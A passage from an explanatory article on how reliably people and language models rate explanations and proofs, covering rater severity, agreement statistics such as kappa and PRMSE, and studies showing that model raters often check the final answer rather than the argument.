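- halo, where a general impression affects the scores on separate criteria
- differential severity, where a rater is stricter with some kinds of work than others

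*Evaluation von Beurteilungen*, a German paper on the method, describes how the evaluator can also calculate a fair score for each piece of work, adjusted for the severity of whoever rated it. This requires some overlap in what the raters score. If A scores only one chatbot's explanations and B only another's, no model can show whether A's lower scores mean that A is stricter or that the first chatbot is worse.

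### One rater who scored higher than the rest

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 chatbots the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Four trained psychology students separately rated the 449 replies. The main scale ran from 1 (the chatbot took the user's claims at face value) to 4 (it consistently treated them as a mental health problem).

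Rater 1's scores averaged 2.47, while the other three raters' averages ranged from 2.09 to 2.21. Weighted kappa was 0.91 to 0.95 among those three, but 0.68 to 0.70 between each of them and Rater 1. Krippendorff's alpha for all four was 0.76, which on its own would suggest moderate disagreement throughout the group.

A steady offset in Rater 1's severity can explain only a small part of the lower agreement, though Sterna and colleagues attribute the drop to that offset. The scores were widely spread, with a median rating of 1 for more than half of the replies and 4 for about a quarter. With that much spread, adding a third of a point to every score from one rater would lower a weighted kappa of 0.93 only to about 0.90. Rater 1 must also have differed from the other raters much more on some replies than on others. The researchers used the median of the four ratings, which limits the influence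 of one unusual rater whether or not that rater's offset is steady.

The same raters also flagged replies that told the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. The share each rater flagged ranged from 6% to 38%, and alpha was 0.17. Adding more raters with the same instructions would not have fixed this, because the raters had understood the definition differently. The researchers replaced that definition with two narrower ones, and one person recoded the flagged replies. A second coder checked a sample and agreed on 95% of cases for advice to step away from the chatbot (kappa 0.90) and 84% for any referral to professional help (kappa 0.68). The second coder was still a little stricter than the first, and this was true of all nine remaining disagreements.

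### Severity in model raters

Model raters can differ in severity far more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a model by correlation would not have revealed the 219-point range in severity. On a set of English essays, two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the range across models was 15 to 33%.

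A model's severity on one task does not reliably predict its severity on another. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 models were stricter than the human scores. *Rating the Raters* (2026), however, applied a Rasch model to hate speech ratings and found that every language model was less severe than the median person. Models from the same company could also differ widely in severity.

At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores from one of Sunkavalli's strict models. Adding a constant to the model's scores, calculated from 100 essays with human scores, cut this to 10%, but another 16% of the essays now passed on the model's scores after failing on the human scores. A constant corrects the model's average score but not its disagreements about particular essays. On some essay sets, the models were also harsher on good essays than on weak ones, which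 a constant can't correct either.

### Why repeated runs do not add a second rater

A model rater can give a different score when it rates the same text again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured this by running three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbots or declared a tie in 761 conversations. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across each model's three runs.

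| Model rater | Consistency of summaries | Choice between chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. On the summaries, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy against human labels by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling, so that each model always gave the same answer, lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. These drops are no larger than the usual differences between single runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing the variation hurts performance.

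Running a model repeatedly shows how stable its scores are, but every run applies the same severity, reads the rubric the same way and overlooks the same things. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a pilot in which a model gave each of 20 responses the same score on both occasions. The reliability was 1.000, and it would have been 1.000 even if the scores were wrong.

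Because Sunkavalli repeated the runs, the remaining variance can be divided into a model's consistent tendency to score a particular essay high or low and the variation between runs. The table gives each source's share of the variance, except the 4.5% that came from the choice of essay question.

| Source of variance | Share | Do more runs reduce its effect? | Do more models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% | Not an error | Not an error |
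| Severity of the model | 16.7% | No | Yes |
| A model's lasting view of a particular essay | 14.3% | No | Yes |
| Variation between runs | 7.8% | Yes | Yes |

With these figures, one model scoring once would rank essays on the same question with a reliability of 0.72. More runs of that model could not raise this above 0.80, but two models with one run each would reach 0.84. Even 0.84 may overstate accuracy, because any mistake that all the models share counts as a real difference between essays.

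The same applies to the average of many ratings. Messing had three models judge the safety of 141 chatbot responses and measured the sources of uncertainty in the average. The choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the variance, models' differing views of particular responses for 16.7%, and variation between runs for less than 0.5%. Using three models and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight runs would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost of using one model and one prompt.

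### Prompt wording

The wording of the instructions also causes variation. It hardly affected the average in Messing's study (less than 0.5% of the variance), but the same wording affected different models differently, which added 12.4%. An evaluator can measure the effect by giving a model the same explanations and rubric with several versions of the instructions. Zhu recommends this design because it works even for a model that gives the same answer on every run, but warns that three versions give only a rough estimate.

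Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested wording with seven models and four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Item response theory, the family of methods to which the Rasch model belongs, estimates the quality of a piece of work separately from the properties of whatever measures it. The researchers treated each version of the prompt as a separate test question and used the *graded response model*:

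P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β<sub>k</sub>)))

Here θ is the quality of the work, which is the same for all four versions. Each version has its own α, which measures how sharply scores respond to quality, and its own thresholds β<sub>k</sub>. A wording that makes the model stricter has higher thresholds.

Choi and colleagues set two requirements. For each version, they measured how much estimated quality varied among pieces of work with the same score, and the standard deviation of this measure across versions had to be no more than 10% of its average. Reliability also had to be at least 0.70, meaning that at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflected real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No model met both requirements on all 20 criteria, which covered summaries, conversations, chatbot responses and images. GPT-4o did best, meeting both on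 six criteria.

On images, the models' reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but changes in wording had large effects. On whether a conversation was understandable, all seven models had reliabilities of only 0.34 to 0.53. In a follow-up test on conversations, more detailed instructions mostly made the models less sensitive to wording.

The researchers read a low reliability as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the scored work varies. In Zhu's simulations of a related coefficient, the same error rate produced values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the responses varied. The results for understandable conversations fit this objection, since all seven models did badly on that criterion, which allowed only two scores. As with kappa, a low value may only mean that the sample has few invalid explanations,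 so an evaluator should not reject a model rater for low reliability alone.

### Changes of model version

A company can replace a model between rounds of scoring. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five. The largest change was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which scored the same essays 133 points lower on average. A school that switched versions between two year groups could mistake the lower scores for a steep decline in its pupils' writing.

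An evaluator should therefore record the exact version and keep a fixed set of explanations to score again whenever it changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100. If each verdict is either valid or invalid, the set should include plenty of explanations near the boundary between the two, because a change in severity will have little effect on the verdicts for the others.

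## Using a language model as the second rater

An evaluator who uses a language model as the second rater has to decide how closely it must agree with people. Testing organisations faced the same decision with essay-scoring software, and they often follow guidelines that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer published in 2012. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives the thresholds from those guidelines.

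- Weighted kappa (with quadratic weights) or the correlation between the software's scores and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Weighted kappa between the software and a human should be less than 0.10 below weighted kappa between two humans.
- The software's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the software accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. The limit on lost agreement compares the software's agreement with a human rater to the agreement between two human raters on the same task. The limit on the difference in averages detects scoring that is consistently too harsh, which a correlation misses. Williamson, Xi and Breyer wrote these rules for software whose scores would be combined with a human's, and suggested that software that scores alone might need stricter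 ones. They also recommended checking each group of students separately. For explanations, the groups could be different chatbots, subjects or types of question.

Some of these limits are too loose when invalid explanations are rare. Suppose human raters judge 10% of explanations invalid. The standard deviation of their verdicts is √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30, so a limit of 0.15 standard deviations allows a difference of 4.5 percentage points. A model could judge anywhere from 5.5% to 14.5% of explanations invalid and stay within the limit. The rule about lost agreement is also easy to pass when the humans agree poorly. If their kappa is 0.33, a model with a kappa of 0.25 passes because it loses only 0.08.

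### Comparing the model with an average human

A low correlation between a model and one human may be partly the human's fault. Researchers at ETS therefore proposed a measure that compares the model with T, the average score that a response would get from all possible human raters. They call it the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between the model's scores and T) / (variance of T)

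It is 1 if the model predicts T perfectly, and 0 if the model does no better than giving every response the average score. Nobody can observe T, but an evaluator can estimate both parts of the fraction if two humans have scored some of the responses. Suppose the human scores have a variance of 1.00, two humans' scores correlate at 0.60, and the average squared difference between the model's score and one human's is 0.55.

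1. The variance of T is 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60. The other 0.40 is error by individual raters.
2. The 0.55 includes that 0.40, so the average squared difference between the model's scores and T is 0.15.
3. PRMSE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.75.

If the model's scores have the best possible average and spread, their correlation with one human's scores is 0.67 in this example. This falls below the 0.70 threshold because the humans are inconsistent, even though the model predicts their average fairly well.

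To find out how high PRMSE should be, Casabianca and colleagues deliberately worsened the automated scores for one writing question in an English test and recalculated the results of 11,532 pupils. On a shortened version of the test, when PRMSE was below 0.70, between 1% and 10% of pupils were placed at a different performance level than with human scores. The researchers suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum and recommend also weighing other evidence unless PRMSE is above about 0.95. These figures are tentative because they come from a single question.

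PRMSE is a poor check on severity. If the model's average differs from the human average by d standard deviations of T, PRMSE falls by only d². In one of the tests, PRMSE was still 0.85 after a shift of 0.37 standard deviations. An evaluator who wants the rate of invalid explanations should therefore compare the model's rate with the humans' directly. Since T is an average of human scores, a model that makes the same mistakes as the humans will also get a high PRMSE.

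### Ofqual's principles

In England, examination boards may not let AI alone determine a student's mark in a qualification that Ofqual regulates. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Joanna Williamson (2026) attributes this rule to the requirement for human judgement and the risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. (She is not the Williamson of the 2012 guidelines.) Ofqual has since updated its policy, but its approach "remains the same", according to the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

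The working paper treats agreement with human marks as necessary but insufficient evidence. Two trained humans disagree mostly because of their individual judgements, but a model may also differ systematically from all humans, for example by marking down every explanation with unusual grammar. An evaluator whose only evidence is agreement can claim that the model predicts human verdicts, but not that it reaches them by judging the argument, because a model could predict many verdicts from an explanation's length or tone.

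No single threshold makes a model acceptable for every purpose. Examination boards have to justify the threshold for each use, and they need more evidence when the model's mark counts for more. Joanna Williamson sees promise in using AI to check human marking. In one design, a human and a model mark separately, and a reviewer looks at the responses they mark differently. This is ordinary double rating with a model as the second rater, but the reviewer doesn't see explanations that both raters wrongly pass.

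### The alternative annotator test

Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a statistical rule for replacing human raters in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The rule tests whether a model matches a group of people about as well as each member of the group does.

1. At least three people and the model rate the same explanations.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and, for each explanation, counts how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with that person.
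3. The evaluator finds the share of explanations on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
4. The model beats the person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the time and money that a model saves, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
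5. The evaluator repeats this for each person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model does better than one person on 8 of 100 explanations and worse on 12, and they tie on 80. The model then does at least as well as the person on a share of 0.88, and the person does at least as well as the model on 0.92. The difference is −0.04, with a standard error of about 0.045. With an allowance of 0.2, the model counts as beating this person because the difference is significantly above −0.2. It does not with an allowance of 0.1, since the difference is not significantly above −0.1.

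When one verdict is rare, the test can favor a model that never gives it. Suppose three experts agree that 10 of 100 explanations are invalid, and a model rates all 100 valid. The model ties with each expert on 90 explanations and loses on 10, so the difference is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.03. That is more than three standard errors above the −0.2 cutoff, so the model beats all three experts despite missing every invalid explanation. If 50 of the 100 were invalid, the same model would lose to all three experts. An evaluator should use a sample with plenty of invalid explanations and also report how many of those the model flagged.

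### Agreement on the answer but not the reason

A model can pass any of these tests on one judgement and fail it on another judgement about the same text. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tried to measure how often language models notice a necessary part of a mathematics problem and then drop or misuse it, a failure Beesetty called "compositional collapse". Twelve models answered 22 school-level word problems, built from eight templates, in up to nine languages each. Claude Sonnet 5 rated all 2,316 usable responses. It had the answer key and quoted any evidence it found for each of several kinds of failure.

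Native speakers, one for each of the study's 11 languages, then judged 179 of the responses. They agreed with the model rater about answer correctness on 97.8% of them, for a kappa of 0.932. The few disagreements came from responses that had been cut short. For the 142 answers that a speaker judged wrong, Beesetty also asked whether the response showed the failure. On that question, the speakers and the model rater agreed 50.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.093.

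The two sets of verdicts on the 142 wrong answers were as follows.

| | Human: failure present | Human: failure absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Model rater: failure present** | 38 | 56 |
| **Model rater: failure absent** | 14 | 34 |

The model rater reported the failure in 66.2% of these responses, and the humans reported it in 36.6%. Because the humans considered the failure only when the answer was wrong, the study does not show how well either would judge explanations for correct answers.

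### Why it took a second human to find the cause

A kappa of 0.093 between one human and one model could arise because the definition is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, because the human was unusually strict, or because the model applied a different standard. More verdicts from the same two raters cannot show which explanation is correct.

Beesetty therefore had a different native speaker of each language rate the 142 responses again, without seeing the earlier ratings. The second group answered "unclear" for 21. On the other 121, the two sets of human ratings had a kappa of 0.659 and differed on 20 responses, 9 in one direction and 11 in the other. People could apply the definition fairly consistently, so the problem lay with the model rater or its instructions.

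A second model would have been a poor substitute for the second human. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the original instructions, had a kappa of 0.333 with the first model rater on those 121 responses, but no more than 0.090 with either human. An evaluator with one human and two models might have concluded that the human was the outlier.

The humans and the model worked from different instructions. The model's definition included parts of a problem that were "noticed or invented" in a response, while the humans' definition left out invented parts. The model had to look for evidence of every kind of failure, which may have made it more likely to find some, while the humans answered a single yes/no question. Only the humans had an example. The model was also told to judge responses against the answer key. Beesetty then gave the same model the humans' instructions word for word and had it rate the 142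 responses again.

| Raters | Responses | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human and second human | 121 | 83.5% | 0.659 |
| First human and model, original instructions | 121 | 50.4% | 0.074 |
| Second human and model, original instructions | 121 | 52.1% | 0.094 |
| First human and model, humans' instructions | 106 | 77.4% | 0.537 |
| Second human and model, humans' instructions | 106 | 82.1% | 0.636 |
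| Model, original instructions and humans' instructions | 106 | 58.5% | 0.197 |

The model now reported the failure in 44.3% of the responses, close to the humans' 40.5% and 42.1%. It agreed with the humans far better than with its own earlier verdicts. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from the instructions, though the experiment does not show which of the four differences mattered most. The humans and the model were also given the same example this time, so they may have agreed partly because it led them all to the same narrow reading.

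The kappa between the two humans was 0.659. The model's kappa was 0.02 lower with the second human, which is acceptable under the 2012 guidelines, and 0.12 lower with the first, which is not. The comparison is rough because the model answered "unclear" for 15 of the 121 responses. None of the three kappas reached 0.70.

### Overlapping categories and faulty translations

In its original verdicts, the model rater judged 1,546 responses wrong, and 50.1% of these had evidence for more than one kind of failure. Nearly all of the overlapping cases combined compositional collapse with "reasoning drift", in which correct early steps lead to a later error that spreads through the rest of the solution. Beesetty's software gave each response a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match.

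The order of the tests largely determined the result. When the software tested for compositional collapse first, it counted every response with evidence of collapse, which made up 76.4% of failures. When it tested for collapse last, it counted only responses with evidence of collapse alone, and the share fell to 26.4%. Testing for drift before collapse changed the most common failure in 11 of the 12 models. A rubric for explanations can avoid this problem by having raters record every fault, or by defining which fault takes priority before rating begins.

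Beesetty also traced part of the disagreement between the humans and the model rater to two math problems. The model rater reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first human across all 142 responses, but 1.17 times as often when those two problems were excluded. The English version of both problems gave each of Ibrahim's dogs "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The answer key listed 89% of the dogs as spotted, while the translated text supported 11%.

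None of the 12 models gave the expected answer to these problems in Bengali or Chinese. The model rater counted the mismatch with the answer key as a failure of reasoning and reported collapse in 27 of the 32 responses that people also judged. The two human raters reported it in 4 and 8. The second Chinese reviewer wrote that the answering model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the question did not mention spots.

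An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation missed this defect because all the numbers were still there. It did find other defects. One problem had eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes, but the Chinese version made every apartment vacant, which changed the total from 40 to 500.

The bad translations explain much of the difference in rates but not the low agreement. With both problems removed, kappa between the first human and the model rater rose only to 0.180. An evaluator who compared only the rates, 56.5% for the model and 48.2% for the human, could have missed that the two raters mostly flagged different responses.

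### Grading olympiad proofs

Experts can also disagree about long arguments, which limits how closely a model can match any one of them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors designed to lose particular marks. Two experts separately graded the 48 altered solutions from 0 to 7. Their weighted kappa was 0.76 and their correlation was 0.89, but they gave the same grade to only 58% of the solutions. Their grades were within one point on 85% and within two points on 94%.

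No model matched the experts' weighted kappa or correlation. Every model stayed below a weighted kappa of 0.70, even with a correct solution, the marking scheme, and the most common of 16 grades used as the final grade. Without those materials, the best model reached 0.53. Many models also gave grades that were too high. With one standard prompt, three of the four models examined most closely gave grades between 1.4 and 2.2 points too high on average. An error that large could give many failing proofs a passing grade.

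Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a case for each grade from 0 to 7 and then judge how fair those cases were, returning more often to the grades that looked most promising. Compared with the best prompt under majority voting, this raised weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. It did not improve on the 0.66 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four models. These figures come from only 48 solutions with deliberately inserted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than the errors chatbots make on their own.

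### Why averages can agree when single verdicts do not

Google DeepMind built a proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, compared its scores with those of human experts on proofs that 14 publicly available models wrote for 60 problems. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. Across 170 of the company's internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

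Each of these correlations compares models' average scores. Individual grades can be far less accurate than the averages. Suppose the grader is typically wrong by 2 points out of 7, too high as often as too low, and its errors on different problems are unrelated. Its average over 30 problems will typically be wrong by 2 / √30 = 0.37 points, or about 5% of the maximum. The experts' scores for the 14 models on the easier problems ranged from 12% to 89%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Errors of 5 percentage points would hardly affect the order of models so far apart, and the correlation would still be about 0.98.

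In a separate test, models graded 1,000 solutions as correct, almost correct, partially correct or incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the same grade as the experts for 54.0% of the solutions, while guessing would give about 25%. Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast with the high correlations partly to the averaging. The test was also harder because the models had no reference solutions or guidelines. Checking final answers was much easier, and another grader based on Gemini matched human judgements on 791 of 800.

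The rate of invalid explanations is an average, so a model rater can estimate it well despite many wrong verdicts, but only if the errors cancel out. If the rater passes 20 invalid explanations and fails 20 valid ones, the rate is exactly right. If it passes 20 invalid explanations but fails no valid ones, the rate is too low, and a correlation between the two raters' averages may not reveal this. A high correlation across very different chatbots also doesn't show that the rater can distinguish two similar ones.

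Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes penalised correct but unconventional solutions. They recommend using it alongside human checks when individual grades matter.

### Repeatable raters with a position bias

A model rater can also choose between two explanations instead of grading each one. The 21 model raters in *Reliability without Validity* chose between chatbots' responses in this way. Their raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was far above their kappa. Chance agreement may not be the only reason, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

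The models' ranking also changed with the task. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa (0.465) on MT-Bench, where people had chosen the response they preferred, but was close to the bottom (0.283) on JudgeBench, where one response was objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa rose from 0.489 on MT-Bench to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Doing well at judging preferences is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge whether an argument is correct.

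The researchers tested for position bias by showing the models each pair of responses in both orders. A model that judged only the content would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose its favoured position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%. Yet both were among the most consistent raters across repeated runs, with reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988. Most of the other models had much smaller biases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none.

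An evaluator who has a model compare two chatbots' explanations should show it every pair in both orders. If the model's choice changes with the order, the evaluator can record a tie or send the pair to a human.

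## When a model rater checks the answer instead of the argument

A language model that can answer a question correctly can rate an explanation without following its argument. It can work out the answer itself and pass the explanation only if it reaches the same answer. These ratings will usually be right, because explanations for wrong answers are nearly always invalid and most explanations for correct answers are valid.

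Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers, all with invalid explanations, and 100 correct answers, 10 of them with invalid explanations. A rater that checks only whether the answer is correct is right about 190 of the 200 explanations, and its kappa with the true verdicts is 0.90. But it misses all 10 invalid explanations for correct answers. Among the correct answers, its kappa is 0, and it would report that 0% of the explanations are invalid instead of 10%.

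### Flawed solutions that keep the right answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a set of solutions on which this shortcut fails. They introduced four kinds of flaw into sound solutions to school and competition mathematics problems, producing 1,001 versions that kept the original final answer.

| Flaw | What the researchers did | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
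| Missing premise | Removed a fact from the question, so the solution uses information nobody gave | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in a random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had a language model assert the answer in academic language without deriving it | 256 |

For comparison, the study also used 861 sound solutions with correct answers and 861 flawed solutions with wrong answers. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3 without an answer key. A 3 meant the solution was flawless, and any lower grade counted as detecting a flaw.

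Every model passed at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and flagged at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on flawed solutions with correct answers. The best, Claude Fable 5, flagged 83.4% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78.9%, but DeepSeek R1 flagged only 53.7%, GPT-5 51.6% and o1 25.2%. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, so the problems were not too hard for them.

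A language model had written the solutions with wrong answers, so the raters might have recognised its style. To check this, the researchers had the same model write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested still flagged between 89% and almost 100% of them.

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 American adults, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. The participants flagged 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with correct answers. GPT-5's detection rate for flawed solutions was more than 45 percentage points lower when the answer was correct.

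The people graded only primary-school word problems, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on those. The people were also stricter, failing 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model failed more than 9.5%. On solutions with correct answers, the people's balanced accuracy works out at 79%, compared with between 71% and 74% for GPT-5 and about 87% or higher for Claude Fable 5. The people outperformed some of the models but not the best one, though their verdicts depended much less than the models' did on whether the answer was right.

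Experts can find these flaws hard to identify too. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked programmers what was wrong with arguments about whether a piece of code worked. The programmers' descriptions of the flaw matched the reference description 59.6% of the time when the argument reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26.4% of the time when it reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. Recchia and colleagues add that some of these flaws may be ambiguous even to skilled programmers.

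### Whether missing and shuffled steps are fair tests

In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40 miles remaining, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops. The researchers had deleted the step in between, 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 noted that the 15 miles never appeared in the solution, but assumed that the student had "internally used" the figure and gave full marks.

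Many teachers would do the same. In the *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) from AQA, an English examination board, a correct response generally earns full marks when the question does not ask for working. If examiners are unsure whether a student used a wrong method, they give the student the benefit of the doubt. Henry's explanation would also count as valid under most rubrics, because almost anyone who can follow the rest of it can subtract 15 from 40.

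The people in Sun and colleagues' study performed close to chance on missing steps. The grading instructions listed "logical leaps" as an error, and one worked example showed a shuffled solution graded 1, but none showed a solution with a deleted step. Low scores on this kind of flaw may therefore partly reflect disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out.

GPT-5.4 gave full marks to one solution with shuffled steps, commenting that the order was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw. The score went against the worked example, but the steps were all true and together established the answer, so the explanation was arguably valid, though hard to read.

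The table shows how often three open models flagged each kind of flaw in a follow-up test. The models were told to fail any solution with logical gaps or leaps, even if its answer was right.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

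Circular reasoning is the clearest test of whether a rater checks only the answer, because the answer is right but the text gives no real argument for it. A missing premise is a less clear test, because it leaves the question without an answer that the rater could confirm by solving it. The models did best on circular reasoning and worst on the two kinds of flaw that are easiest to dispute, which make up almost half of the 1,001 solutions. The overall scores therefore probably exaggerate how often a model rater passes an argument that a teacher would reject.

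Model raters also accept explanations with omissions that matter. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution to a formal logic puzzle drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connected them. A formal step-by-step checker rejected the solution, but the language models accepted it. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), researchers inspected 17 solutions on which their model rater disagreed with GPT-5.4. The rater had wrongly accepted 10 that left out an important step, though most of those 10 used an approach that could have worked if completed. A rubric can help by including one example of an omission that a reader can easily fill and one that makes the explanation fail.

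### Evidence that the answer affects the verdict

To test how much the answer influences the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had judged correct and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the steps unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts switched from correct to incorrect, depending on the model. The researchers then kept the original text and replaced only the model's internal activity at the answer with the activity that the altered answer had produced. This switched between 52% and 86% of the verdicts.

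These results show that the answer strongly affects the verdict, but they don't show that the models found the original flaw once the answer was wrong. A rater that missed the flaw but followed the steps would also reject the solution, because its last line no longer matched the steps. For example, GPT-oss-20B passed an algebra solution consisting of invented principles. After the researchers changed a coefficient in the answer from 21 to 22, it recalculated the expression and rejected the solution because of the coefficient. It also passed a solution after noting that the calculation was missing, and passed it again with a wrong answer.

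The raters' written reasoning also suggests that they often solved the problem first and then looked for the same answer in the solution. Sun and colleagues used a language model to classify this reasoning, and its labels matched human labels on 73 of 100 examples. Kappa, calculated from their counts, is 0.45, so the classifications are only a rough guide. The written reasoning may also not reflect how a rater reached its verdict.

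Sun and colleagues call this pattern "answer confirmation bias" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards models mainly for correct answers. They did not test that explanation.

### Physics solutions with and without the key

Planted flaws may differ from the mistakes that chatbots make on their own. The 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled have no planted flaws. Of these, 130 contain no false statement and 107 contain one, 83 with wrong answers and 24 with correct ones. Eight model raters looked for the first false step in each solution, with and without the answer key. When given the key, the raters were also told that it was known to be correct and that a solution with the right answer could still contain a false step.

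| Average over the eight raters | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all solutions | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Balanced accuracy, correct answers only | 0.586 | 0.597 |
| Share of errors located at the right step | 0.261 | 0.379 |

The key made the raters look much better overall, but it hardly changed their balanced accuracy on correct answers (chance is 0.5). With the key, the share of errors they detected rose by 0.299 when the answer was wrong and fell by 0.083 when it was correct (95% confidence interval for the fall in detection: −0.196 to +0.030). There is no sign that the key helped raters detect errors behind correct answers, but with only 24 such solutions, the result does not establish that it made detection worse.

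A rule that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the key, without reading any of the steps, would beat the eight raters' average.

1. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers and none of the 24 with correct answers and an error. Its sensitivity, the share of flawed solutions it flags, would be 83 / 107 = 0.776.
2. It would pass all 130 solutions without errors, so its specificity, the share of sound solutions it passes, would be 1.
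3. Its balanced accuracy would be (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888.

Giving raters the answer key also made large differences between them hard to see. Claude Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 without the key, compared with 0.528 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. When given the key, they detected 98.8% and 96.2%, respectively, of the errors in solutions with wrong answers. An evaluator who tested them only on those solutions would conclude that they were about equally good.

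Most of the 24 errors in solutions with correct answers did not damage the main argument, but these raters had instructions to flag any false statement. Without the key, they flagged the two substantive failures 87.5% of the time and the other kinds of error about half the time, though two solutions are too few to establish a pattern.

### Swapping the key

The solutions with correct answers might differ from those with wrong answers in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment with seven of the raters. They kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they told the rater was correct.

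For 82 solutions with wrong answers, replacing the true key with the solution's own wrong answer lowered the share that the raters flagged by 65.9 percentage points. This left the share 38.9 points below what it was with no key. The false key therefore led raters to pass errors that they could find unaided. In 177 cases, a rater had located the first false step exactly without a key. The raters passed 2 of these with the true key and 98 with the false key.

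For 50 solutions without errors, the researchers replaced the correct answer key with a wrong answer that another model had produced for the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 199 cases, a rater passed a solution when given the correct key but flagged it when given the wrong one. In 165 of these, the rater identified the error as a step in the middle of the argument rather than the conclusion. The response format may have contributed, because raters had to give the number of the first false step.

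False answer keys also misled stronger raters. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no key, but only 19.2% when it had a false key that matched those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

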